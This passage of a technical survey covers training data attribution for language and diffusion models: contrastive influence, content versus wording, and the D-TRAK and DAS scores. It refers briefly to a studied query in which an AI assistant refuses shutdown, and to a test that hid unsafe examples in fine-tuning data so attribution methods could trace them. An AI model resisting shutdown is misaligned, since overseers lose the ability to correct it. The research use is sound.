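Sindlinger and colleagues made that comparison using K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without the final scale correction. They also ranked training sentences by the negative of the influence on the incorrect sentence alone. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contain the construction being tested. For facts, a sentence counted only if it named both entities, such as Paris and France.

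The next table gives the best precision among the three influence methods when they used the contrast, for models trained on 5.6 billion tokens of mixed text or 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The last column compares K-FAC's ranking using the contrast with its ranking using the correct sentence alone.

| Type of pair | Best influence method | BM25 | Contrast needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 30% | 100% | Yes |
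| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 51% | Lower | Yes |
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Lower | No |
| Word order in questions | 50% | About the same | No |
| Facts, mixed text | 35% | Lower | No |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower | No |

The figure for negative polarity items (words that normally need a negation) is rough because only 33 pairs passed the check that the model had learned the behaviour from the sentences in question. Precision on reflexives was clearly higher for models trained on less text. For the other constructions, the amount of training text, from 68 million tokens upwards, made only a modest difference.

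A plausible reason reflexives need the contrast is that most of "The boy hurt himself" has nothing to do with reflexives. The gradient of the whole sentence also reflects how the model predicts "boy" and "hurt", and the subtraction mostly removes that part. In "There are few cars", the opening words are already part of the construction, so the sentence alone is enough to find relevant examples.

The incorrect sentence alone gave a weaker signal than the correct one for every construction and for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that the correct sentence is a single well-defined target, whereas "herself" is only one of several wrong forms that could replace it. Similarly, each wrong answer to a factual question is one of many, and no training sentences support it.

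For facts, another weakness of the contrast is that it often gives high ranks to sentences that name only one of the two entities. In the Wikipedia model, these made up 66% of the ten highest-ranked sentences, and just 19% named both. Some sentences that name only one entity may still affect the answer. If many sentences mention France, the model may become more likely to answer "France" to any question about a country, and so get some of those questions right.

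Subtracting the score for "Germany" after "Paris is in" doesn't remove this effect, because a general tendency to say "France" raises "France" relative to "Germany". Also subtracting the same difference between "France" and "Germany" after "Berlin is in" could remove it. This would cancel the influence of a document that makes "France" more likely everywhere, but not that of a document that links Paris to France. Sindlinger and colleagues did not try this.

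Length can also distort a comparison of two answers. A sum of log-probabilities tends to favour the answer with fewer tokens, and the tokeniser in these experiments splits "himself" in two but keeps the other reflexives whole. When Sindlinger and colleagues used per-token averages to decide which pairs the models had learned, the number of learned reflexive pairs fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, the number fell from 33 to 8 and precision fell from 51% to 28%. K-FAC remained the best of the three influence methods throughout.

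### Choosing the alternative

The main weakness of a contrastive measurement is that its result depends on which alternative is chosen, and a real output doesn't come with one. In the four-example case, the alternative to A could be B, C, or either of them. If it is either of them, the measurement is log p(A) − log(p(B) + p(C)).

| Example | Push on the logits of A, B, C | A against B | A against C | A against B or C |
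|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, −1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Example 4 is irrelevant to why the model preferred A to B, but ties for first place in explaining why it preferred A to C. The last column shows the log-odds margin of A, which in effect contrasts A with every other answer, while the runner-up margin contrasts it with only the most likely alternative. Neither margin requires a person to supply an alternative. For a long text, however, no one can list all the other answers, and the most likely alternative may differ from the output only in punctuation.

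A human correction suits the question "why did the model make this mistake?" because it shows what the model should have written. If the edits are minimal, as they were in Ladhak and colleagues' work, the two outputs differ in little besides the mistake. They used only 5 to 20 corrected outputs per task. In a test on the Wales–Scotland swap without the classifier, going from 5 to 15 examples raised average precision only from 68% to 72%. The person correcting the text still decides what counts as a mistake, and a correction that also improves the style will bring documents about style into the ranking.

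Making minimal edits by rule takes less labour, because replacing one name or pronoun is easy to automate. BLiMP's templates produce thousands of pairs this way. The method suits grammar and simple facts, but no rule can easily turn a misleading argument into a sound one by changing a few words. Where several wrong forms are equally natural, averaging the contrast over them makes the result less dependent on any one. If the question is about meaning, the measurement can sum the probabilities of many phrasings on each side. A judge's scores over many sampled answers can also replace the single alternative.

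For a fine-tuned model, the base model's answer to the same prompt can also serve as the comparison answer. This contrast targets the data that made the new answer more likely relative to the old one, which developers often want to identify after fine-tuning has gone wrong. None of the three studies above tried this comparison. The likely drawback is that the base model's answer may differ in length and format as well as content, and those differences won't cancel.

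### A contrast on the training side

A contrast in φ doesn't always help by itself. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compares contrasts in the model's behaviour, in the training data, and in both. In its test with corrupted answers, a method that compares the model's internal representations scored 0.10 without any contrast. In three of the four layers tested, a contrast in behaviour alone lowered the score to about 0.05, while contrasts in both raised it to about 0.98. The gap was much smaller in the last layer, 0.47 against 0.56 without normalising the representations. With corrupted explanations, contrasts in both reached only 0.48 in the first layer, against 0.07 for behaviour alone.

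In terms of influence functions, a contrast on the training side changes what the score estimates. If a training example has the answer t and could have had the answer t′, the score estimates the effect of replacing one with the other, instead of the effect of giving the example more weight:

effect of replacing t with t′ ≈ −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ (∇ℓ(t′) − ∇ℓ(t))

Contrasting the training example's answer with an alternative cancels the parts of the example that are unrelated to its answer, just as the shared parts of the two outputs cancel in φ. This suits the question "which wrong labels caused this error?" better than "which documents taught the model this?". It also requires an alternative for every training example, which is easy to supply for a label or a single name but hard for an ordinary web page.

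## The content of a text or its exact wording

Suppose a model writes "She lived in Ghent." about a painter, and the user wants to know where it learned this. The log-probability of the text depends on its exact wording, so a training document can raise the log-probability without making the model any more likely to say that she lived in Ghent. The document might only make the model more likely to use this wording instead of "Her home was in Ghent".

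The choice between measuring content and exact wording matters less if the model treats differently worded texts with the same meaning in similar ways, because training on a document that uses one wording will then also raise the probability of the others.

### Words in small models, themes in large ones

Grosse and colleagues found the same pattern in other queries as in the shutdown refusal. The smallest model's top texts shared words with the query, while the largest model's shared its theme. In one query, an AI assistant rejects a proposal to trade a little harm for extra helpfulness and warns of "a race to the bottom". The smallest model's top text was about parody and happened to contain that phrase, while the largest model's was about designing objectives for AI agents so that they don't cause damage. In another query, a user asks for false answers and the assistant writes that Justin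 Bieber is prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 texts all contained keywords from the query, such as "Nickelback", while the largest model's included political satire, fake news and parodies.

Another query was a binary search program whose variables had uninformative names such as A, B and C. An influential text for the smallest model simply repeated those letters, while one for the largest was a binary search written in Java. The models differed less on simple facts. When the query was that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's influential texts often contained the answer.

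To test influence across languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten English texts with the most influence on the shutdown refusal and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of it. They did the same for a simple factual query. In the smallest model, the English texts had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. The test covers only texts that were influential in English, so it doesn't show which texts most influence a Korean answer.

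These findings date from 2023 and are based on a few dozen queries, with examples chosen for display. Grosse and colleagues also skipped texts whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant. A shared phrase can produce that pattern, so the filter may make the lists look more thematic than the raw rankings. But they applied the filter to every model size, so it can't easily explain the difference between small and large models.

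### Word order and layers

The same work found a limit to how much a training text can vary and still keep its influence. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", set φ to cover only the name, and measured the influence of artificial training sentences. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the rest. Without the name, the influence fell to almost zero. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence then made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

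A document could therefore describe the office in many ways, but to have much influence it had to contain the answer at a point where the model had to predict it from the description. Translation showed the same effect. One text with English sentences followed by their Mandarin versions had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order of the languages reduced the influence to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

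Grosse and colleagues suggest that the network uses its lower layers to process words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next word. On this account, a training sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers process the name, which doesn't help the upper layers predict it. They caution that influence functions account only for small changes around the final parameters, so full training might still generalise across word orders.

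They also computed influence separately for each layer. On average, all parts of the largest network contributed about equally. The upper layers contributed most for famous quotations and simple facts, and the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation. When they used only the middle third of the layers, the top text for the inflation query discussed the trade deficit and consumer confidence but didn't mention the Consumer Price Index. When they used only the upper or only the lower third, the top text contained that phrase. Restricting the layers is a way to look for thematic sources without changing φ, but the score then covers only part of a document's effect.

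Later work gives this picture mixed support. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, fine-tuning runs that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in the parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, TRAK failed on short distractors with a model of 4 billion parameters, which is a counterexample to the idea that larger models avoid this dependence on wording.

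### The probability of a set of phrasings

Since the user's question is about the claim, a natural φ is the probability that the model makes the claim in any wording. Let C be a set of completions that all make it. The probability of the set is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so φ = log p(C) = log Σ p(y), with y running over the phrasings in C. Because ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), the gradient is

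∇log p(C) = Σ ∇p(y) / p(C) = Σ [p(y)/p(C)] ∇log p(y)

The weights p(y)/p(C) add up to 1, so the gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual phrasings. Phrasings the model is more likely to produce get more weight.

Suppose the model wrote a phrasing with probability 0.05, and two paraphrases have probabilities 0.20 and 0.15. Then p(C) is 0.40. The phrasing that the user saw has a weight of only 1/8, and the paraphrases have weights of 1/2 and 3/8.

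The next table applies these weights to three made-up training documents. Document J is about another painter but uses the sampled phrasing. K states the fact in a way that makes every phrasing more likely, and L states it in words closer to the paraphrases.

| Document | Change in log p of the sampled phrasing, paraphrase 1, paraphrase 2 | Score on the sampled phrasing | Score on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
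| J | 1, −0.1, −0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| K | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| L | 0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0 | 0.325 |

J ranks first when we measure the sampled phrasing and last when we measure the whole set of phrasings, because it moves probability from the paraphrases to the sampled phrasing without changing the total. L raises the probability of the claim the most, but ranking by the sampled phrasing alone would not show this.

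An identity explains the difference. The probability of a phrasing is the probability of the claim times the probability of choosing that phrasing for it, so

log p(y) = log p(C) + log p(y | C)

Influence scores are linear in φ, so each document's score on the text also splits into a content part and a wording part. J's score of 1 is 0 for content plus 1 for wording. L's score of 0 is 0.325 for content minus 0.325 for wording, because L makes the claim more likely but this way of stating it less likely.

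For one-word answers, the two measurements give nearly the same result, because C might contain only "Ghent" and a few variant spellings. The results differ more as answers get longer and can be phrased in more ways.

If the model almost always makes the claim, the gradient of log p(C) is close to zero, as it is for a single confident answer. Using the log-odds of C avoids this, and so does contrasting C with a set of phrasings of a rival claim, such as that the painter lived in Bruges.

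The formula follows from the rules of probability, but it doesn't appear to have been tried in published attribution work, so no retraining test shows whether it finds better documents.

### Sampling the set and deciding what counts as the same

Nobody can list every way to express a claim, but one can sample many answers to the prompt from the model, keep those that make the claim, and average the gradients of their log-probabilities. The average needs no weights, because a phrasing with probability 0.20 already appears four times as often as one with probability 0.05. In the example, about 40 of 100 answers would make the claim. J's score has a standard deviation of 0.38 across phrasings, so the average over 40 answers has a standard error of 0.06. That is enough to separate J from K and L, but K and L differ by only 0.025, so separating them would take many more samples.

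Paraphrases from a person or another model do need the weights. With equal weights, φ becomes the average log-probability of the phrasings, and J and L both score 0.23, even though one changed only the wording and the other helped the claim most.

Someone must also decide which answers make the same claim. One rule, used to compute semantic entropy (a measure of a model's uncertainty about meaning rather than wording), is that two answers make the same claim if each implies the other. By this rule "She lived in Belgium" is not in C, because it follows from "She lived in Ghent" but doesn't imply it. A user who wants to know why the model thinks the painter was Belgian would need to include both. The gradient formula holds in either case, provided C stays fixed while the parameters vary, which is true if a person or a separate model does the sorting.

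Two long answers rarely agree on every claim, so it is more practical to take one claim at a time, keep the text before it fixed, and sample only the continuation.

The prompt stays the same however many completions C contains. With the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", the model predicts the name from the office for every phrasing in C. Given the results on word order, documents that put the name first would still score low. To find those documents, φ would also have to include prompts that name Pfaff and ask what office he held.

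Another approach drops φ and searches for training texts similar in meaning to the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for Steerling, a model whose developers aligned its internal representations with concepts people can interpret. The system turns an output into a vector and retrieves the training passages with the nearest vectors. The paper describes the result as a scalable proxy for influence, not a causal account.

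Similar meaning is also a loose standard. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares the training examples that different methods retrieve for the same query. Many belong to the same semantic category as the query, but for one query the retrieved examples shared its formatting and had no obvious connection in meaning. A document in the right category may also contain nothing about the claim, or contradict it.

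### Fact tracing and word overlap

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced FTRACE-TREX, the first quantitative benchmark for tracing a model's factual statements. Methods based on gradients and on the model's internal representations were both less precise than BM25, which does not use the model.

The benchmark counts a training text as correct if it expresses the same fact as the query. Such texts usually contain the same names, which gives word search a large advantage. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this advantage on newer models and built a test that reduces it. They took questions about 20 entities and changed the answer in half of the training examples for each one, always in the same way, such as from "Italy" to "Canada". In one altered example, the cheese caciocavallo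 comes from Canada. After fine-tuning, the model may complete "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada", and the method has to find the altered examples that led to this answer.

Jiao and colleagues call the change paraphrasing in their introduction, but it alters the facts and keeps the wording. A method has to find the examples that taught the model a wrong substitution, since the training data doesn't contain Ferrero's sentence in any wording. This is a fair test of influence with little word overlap, but it doesn't show whether a method can identify a reworded claim.

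The table shows the share of correct examples that appear in the top 50 (recall). Jiao and colleagues did not run EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model because it needed too much computation.

| Test and model | BM25 | Similarity of internal representations | Cosine similarity of gradients | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older facts, Pythia-1B | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Older facts, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
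| Older facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.26 | – |
| Changed answers, Pythia-1B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Changed answers, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Changed answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | – |

On the changed answers, each entity has about 62 altered examples on average, so even a perfect list of 50 usually could not reach a recall of 1. The results don't clearly show that larger models make attribution by meaning easier. Cosine similarity did best on the largest model, but the plain gradient dot product's recall fell from 0.47 on both small models to 0.23.

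For the older facts, LESS, a gradient-based method, found far fewer of the texts that state them than BM25 did, but removing the examples it chose lowered accuracy more. Jiao and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked examples and retrained the models, which then got 29% to 37% of the facts right if LESS had chosen the examples and 36% to 49% if BM25 had. The removal test of Yu and colleagues gave a similar result.

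On the changed answers, the three models' wrong-answer rates were 18%, 22% and 27% after removing the top ten examples per entity as ranked by BM25, and 13%, 10% and 1% when ranked by cosine similarity of gradients. The drop is hard to judge without a comparison to random removal. Jiao and colleagues used only queries on which the model gave the altered answer in all five runs, so some decline is likely after any retraining.

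### Changing the text inside φ

Jiao and colleagues also report one of the few direct tests of how much the exact text in φ matters. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned a model, and ranked the data by influence on unsafe answers to a few held-out prompts. They compared two versions of φ, one using the unsafe answers supplied with the dataset and the other using unsafe answers the model had written.

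For Pythia-1B, the five gradient methods had an average precision of 0.48 to 0.72 on one dataset and about 1.0 on another when φ used the supplied answers. When φ used the model's own answers, average precision was below 0.01 on both, about what a random order would give. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy gradients. The supplied answers also came from the same datasets as the hidden examples, so they probably shared their style and format, which may explain much of the higher precision. Both versions of φ concern unsafe answers to similar prompts, so the choice of text can matter a great deal even when the content is similar.

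Jiao and colleagues separated style from content more directly by adding refusals of harmful requests to the training data. These refusals look like the unsafe examples but have the opposite effect. The attribution methods often ranked them near the top. On the largest model, average precision fell from 0.57 to 0.44 for cosine similarity of gradients and from 0.99 to 0.59 for similarity of internal representations. It fell only from 0.83 to 0.82 for WildGuard, a text-safety classifier.

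### Paraphrases and look-alike documents

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested attribution of reworded claims using FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles. They further trained nine language models on the articles and rewritten versions of them, then asked five short questions about each article. A paraphrase of the article counts as a correct source, and so does a text that puts the same facts in a different setting. Look-alike documents, which keep the article's topic, name and style but omit or change the facts needed for the answers, count as wrong.

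They also changed the questions. Some versions replace many content words with unrelated ones, some put the question in a role-play or surround it with irrelevant text, and some ask it indirectly. A method succeeds if any correct version of the source appears in its top ten. The next table gives the success rate averaged over the nine models.

| Question | Best of eleven text-search methods | Text search plus model activations | Trained ranker |
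|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

Li and colleagues trained the ranker on pairs of answers and their known sources, with look-alike documents as negative examples. It learns what a supporting document looks like, but most users couldn't train one because they don't have such pairs for their own data. The activation method starts from the log-probability of the exact answer, as the usual φ does, and uses several approximations to estimate which document's activations would raise it. Combining this method with text search scored an average of only 2 points higher than the better of the two alone.

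The comparison leaves out BM25 and influence functions. Its only word-matching method, MinHash, scored below 1%, but this is weak evidence about word search in general. MinHash compares whole sets of short word sequences, and a one-sentence answer shares few of them with a long article even if both contain the same rare name. BM25 gives rare names a lot of weight, so it might have done far better, as it did on the made-up functions of Yu and colleagues.

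On plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, one search method found the source 4% of the time when it searched with the answer alone, and 29% when it searched with the question and answer together. An answer such as "in 1874" is not a complete claim without its question. An influence function automatically takes the question into account, because φ is the probability of the answer given the prompt.

FakeWiki measures whether a document supports an answer, and Li and colleagues warn that a high rank should not be read as a claim that the document caused the answer. A look-alike document can still influence the answer if the model trained on it, for example by making the model more familiar with the article's subject or teaching it a conflicting fact. An influence method that ranks such a document high might correctly measure its effect and still fail the test.

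### When the wording is the question

Some questions depend on the exact words. If a model reproduces a paragraph of a novel, the novelist wants to know whether the model copied the book, and a review that tells the same story is not the source of the wording. For such questions, the log-probability of the exact text is a better φ than the probability of its content. The wording part, log p(y | C), is more specific still, since attributing it shows which documents led the model to use these words rather than others with the same meaning.

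Grosse and colleagues tested whether influence functions can detect copying, using six queries built on famous passages. For all six, the most influential training texts contained the exact passage. But in the assistant's ordinary replies, they found no clear case of a copied sentence and no single text that dominated the influence on a reply, so there is often no simple answer to which document a typical reply came from.

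The influence score can be tiny even for a copied passage. The top training text for a passage of the Gettysburg Address had an influence of 0.452, but the top text for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* had only 0.009. After "Happy families are all alike", the model probably gives the rest of the line a probability close to 1, which makes the gradient small. Adding one more copy of a line that already appears in many places also changes little. A low score is therefore no evidence that the model didn't memorise the text.

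*OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that searches a model's entire training data, several trillion tokens, in real time for word-for-word matches with passages of the model's output. A match shows that the model could have copied the words, but if the phrase is common, the matching document may have had no effect on the output. If a long passage has no match, it isn't a verbatim copy, but it could still be a close paraphrase.

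## Generated images, where the exact probability is not at hand

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps. Training mixes an image x with random noise ε and teaches a network ε_θ to predict the noise from the mixture:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

As t goes from 1 to the last step T, often 1,000, ᾱ_t falls from about 1 to about 0, so the mixture changes from almost the clean image to almost pure noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at step T, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes a little of it until the image is clean.

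A diffusion model can reach the same picture by many paths from noise, so the picture's probability is an integral over all of them. Even for a 32 × 32 colour picture, each path has 1,000 steps of 3,072 dimensions each. A text's probability under a language model is easier to compute because only one sequence of tokens leads to the text, so its probability is the product of the token probabilities.

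In *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024) consider log p(x) the most natural measurement function φ for a generated image x. It fits the copyright question of whether removing certain works would make the image much less likely. However, log p(x) can be calculated exactly only when the model samples deterministically and the training data have a continuous density. Its gradient is also hard to compute, so attribution usually relies on a proxy.

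### The loss, the bound and the path

The most common stand-in is the model's own training loss on the generated image:

loss(x) = average over t and ε of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

A lower loss stands for a higher probability, so the training images that support a picture are those whose removal would raise its loss.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is never greater than log p(x). Apart from a constant, it is the negative of a weighted sum of the same errors used in the training loss. The training loss weights every step equally. With the noise schedule usually used on small images and the simplest choice of sampling noise, the ELBO's weight is 0.5 at step 1 and about 0.0055 at step 500, so the ELBO depends much more on fine detail than the training loss does.

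If you have saved the whole path from noise to the finished image, φ can be the log-probability of that path, which is easy to compute because each step has a simple Gaussian probability. The resulting attribution explains why the model took that path, but other paths could have led to the same image.

### Functions that work without a clear meaning

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, first applied TRAK to diffusion models with the training loss as φ. They then found, partly by luck, that other functions predicted retraining results better. They called the resulting method D-TRAK and settled on the squared size of the predicted noise:

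square(x) = average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The true noise ε no longer appears in the norm, so this number doesn't measure whether the prediction is right.

The next table gives the LDS for pictures generated by a model trained on 5,000 CIFAR-2 images. The evaluation target is always the training loss on the generated picture, whichever function the method uses. The columns differ in how many of the 1,000 steps the method samples to estimate its averages.

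| Function inside the method | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ELBO | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Squared size of the predicted noise | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average value of the predicted noise | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Largest absolute value of the predicted noise | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Attributing the training loss thus predicted that loss less well than attributing functions that ignore the true noise. Surprisingly, one such function is the average value of the predicted noise, even though there is little reason to attribute that value for its own sake.

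One possible reason is that the two gradients weight the pixels differently. Both are sums over pixels of the gradient of the predicted noise, with weights 2(ε_θ − ε) for the loss and 2ε_θ for the square of the predicted noise. Suppose the true noise in two pixels is (1.0, −0.5) and the model predicts (0.9, −0.4). The loss weights the two pixels by −0.2 and 0.2, and the square weights them by 1.8 and −0.8. Where the model has learned well, the small prediction error shrinks the loss gradient, as the factor 1 − p does in classification, and what remains varies with the random draw of ε. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the square retains more of the information in the gradient of the predicted noise, but they don't claim to have a satisfactory explanation.

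They also tried weights that mix the two terms, 2(ηε_θ − (1−η)ε), where η = 0.5 gives the loss and η = 1 the square. The LDS was lowest for the loss and rose as η moved towards 0 or 1.

D-TRAK changes more than φ: it uses the new function for the query's gradient, the gradients of the training images and the matrix that plays the role of H. Its score therefore no longer estimates the effect of giving a training image more weight. The same is true when Yu and colleagues use log-odds gradients for training documents.

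### Comparing two models' predictions

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to the training loss for a different reason. The loss measures how far a model's predicted distribution is from the real data. Two models can be equally far from the data in different directions, so removing a training image can change the predictions a lot and the loss very little.

For example, suppose the true noise in two pixels is (1, 1). The full model predicts (1.3, 1), and the model retrained without some training image predicts (1, 1.3). Both have a loss of 0.09, so the loss doesn't change. The squared size of the predicted noise is 2.69 in both cases, so D-TRAK's function doesn't change either. But the squared distance between the two predictions is 0.18.

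The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) estimates this distance directly. With θ₋ᵢ for the parameters after retraining without image i, it is

scoreᵢ ≈ average over t and ε of ‖ε_θ(x_t, t) − ε_θ₋ᵢ(x_t, t)‖²

The method avoids retraining by treating the predicted noise as linear in the parameters and estimating the parameter shift with one Newton step, much as an influence function does. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions. It resembles the average of squared scores over a language model's samples, which also measures how much an example changes the output distribution. Like that average, it has no sign, so a training image that made the model less likely to generate the picture can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

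To test their objection, Lin and colleagues generated 60 pictures with a CIFAR-2 model, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained, and generated the pictures again from the same starting noise. The pixel distance between the old and new pictures had a correlation of 0.257 with the change in loss and 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. This difference fits their argument, but with 60 pairs the 95% intervals are roughly 0.00 to 0.48 and 0.26 to 0.66, so it could be partly due to chance.

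They also offer a thought experiment in which a model trained on cats and dogs generates a cat. If the model is trained without the cat images, the same starting noise gives a dog, yet the loss may hardly differ. The argument is convincing if one compares the cat's loss under the old model with the dog's loss under the new one. But φ is the loss on one fixed picture, and a model that has never seen a cat would probably have a higher loss on the cat.

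### The scores side by side

The next table compares the methods on generated images, with 100 sampled steps and the training loss as the evaluation target throughout. ArtBench-2 and ArtBench-5 contain paintings in two and five styles, and the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them. CLIP, a separate network that compares images by content, serves as a baseline that ignores the generator. Journey TRAK applies TRAK to single denoising steps.

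| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Journey TRAK | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| TRAK with the training loss | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D-TRAK | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| DAS | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The scores are higher on real test images. For CIFAR-2, they are 0.24 for TRAK, 0.34 for D-TRAK and 0.43 for DAS. Most users ask about generated images, so the lower scores for those images matter more.

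Oddly, DAS does well at predicting a quantity that its inventors reject. Lin and colleagues justify the test by arguing that, for an optimal noise predictor, the cross term between the prediction error and the difference in predictions averages to zero. The change in loss would then equal the squared distance between the predictions. If so, the loss couldn't stay the same while the predictions changed, and there would be little reason to replace the loss. If not, the table tests DAS on something other than what it measures.

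The retraining test doesn't depend on the loss. Both groups removed the 1,000 training images that ranked highest for a picture, retrained, and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance from the original was 5.90 for TRAK, 8.97 for D-TRAK and 10.58 for DAS. On ArtBench-2, they measured the distance in a compressed version of the picture, and the medians were 168, 188 and 204, respectively. The three methods rank in the same order as in the table.

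A method can also rank training images without any φ. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) compare small patches of the generated picture with patches of every training image, at several noise levels and resolutions. They weight these comparisons using a formula for the ideal noise predictor, assuming the predictor works locally. They report that the method comes close to gradient-based methods on LDS and does much better than other baselines that don't use the model. Like BM25 for text, it doesn't need the model, so it works when the generator is closed. But its ranking depends only on the picture and the training images, so it can't distinguish between two models trained on the same data.

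### Was D-TRAK fitted to its own test?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that Zheng and colleagues chose D-TRAK's changes based on their LDS on diffusion models, and that the changes lack theoretical motivation. They therefore treat TRAK as the proper comparison for their own method, which combines EK-FAC with the real training loss.

The criticism that the method was tuned is fair, but tuning doesn't explain the whole advantage. Zheng and colleagues first saw the advantage on CIFAR-2, and it also appeared on faces and paintings and in the test that regenerates the pictures. Still, users can't justify the method in theory and can trust it only as far as it has been tested, so anyone who applies it to a very different model would have to test it again.

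TRAK and D-TRAK depend on a damping factor, a small number added to the curvature matrix so that it can be inverted. In experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, both methods often failed completely when this factor was too small. Choosing it well with LDS requires retraining many models. EK-FAC worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value. With the loss as φ, it also had a higher LDS than D-TRAK in every setting they tried. They did not compare it with DAS.

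Their experiments also come close to isolating φ, since they changed only the measurement and kept the curvature matrix and the training gradients fixed. The result was as strange as D-TRAK's. The gradient of the training loss predicted how the ELBO would change after retraining better than the gradient of the ELBO did. It was also better at predicting the exact log-probability, which they computed for models trained on CIFAR-2 images with a little noise added to make the data continuous.

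They traced this to individual steps. Using the loss at a noisier step as φ often predicted the change in loss at a cleaner step well, and sometimes significantly better than using the cleaner step's own loss. The ELBO gives the most weight to the cleanest steps, where influence functions do worst.

This problem persisted when Mlodozeniec and colleagues halved the weight of the chosen images instead of removing them, even though influence functions are slopes and should be more accurate for smaller changes. The noisier steps then had the stronger correlation, but with the opposite sign, and the correct φ failed completely for steps up to 200. So a φ that is correct on paper doesn't guarantee a good forecast, and a substitute that works for removal can mislead for a smaller change.

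### Forecasts that the loss will fall

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed random halves of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 50 generated images. Influence functions predicted a decrease about as often as an increase, but the loss actually rose for the vast majority of retrained models. At three of the less noisy diffusion steps on CIFAR-2, it rose every time.

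The influence formula makes this error unavoidable. The training gradients sum to zero at the minimum of the loss, so the scores for any picture also sum to zero. If the formula predicts a rise of 0.02 from removing one half of the data, it must predict a fall of 0.02 from removing the other half. In practice, the model gets worse at the picture whichever half is removed, because it has less to learn from.

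LDS doesn't detect the error, because adding the same amount to every forecast doesn't change their order. A score that predicts a lower loss without a certain image is better read as meaning that the image helped less than the average image. The forecasts also tended to overstate the size of the changes.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a further obstacle with large training sets. The log-probability of a generated picture, its ELBO and its training loss all stayed nearly constant whichever random half of the data the researchers removed. Models trained on separate subsets even produced nearly identical pictures from the same starting noise, as earlier research had found.

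This finding weakens the copyright case for using log p(x). If thousands of images support a picture, removing any one artist's work may barely change the picture's probability, and an accurate score would be close to zero for every artist. But a random half of the training data still contains plenty of images like the ones removed, so the finding doesn't show what happens when every image of one character is removed. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 2% or 10% of images, the loss changed substantially.

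### One denoising step at a time

The measurements above treat the picture as a whole, but a user may want to know why it contains a horse or why the background is white. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) approach this in *The Journey, Not the Destination* by attributing each denoising step separately.

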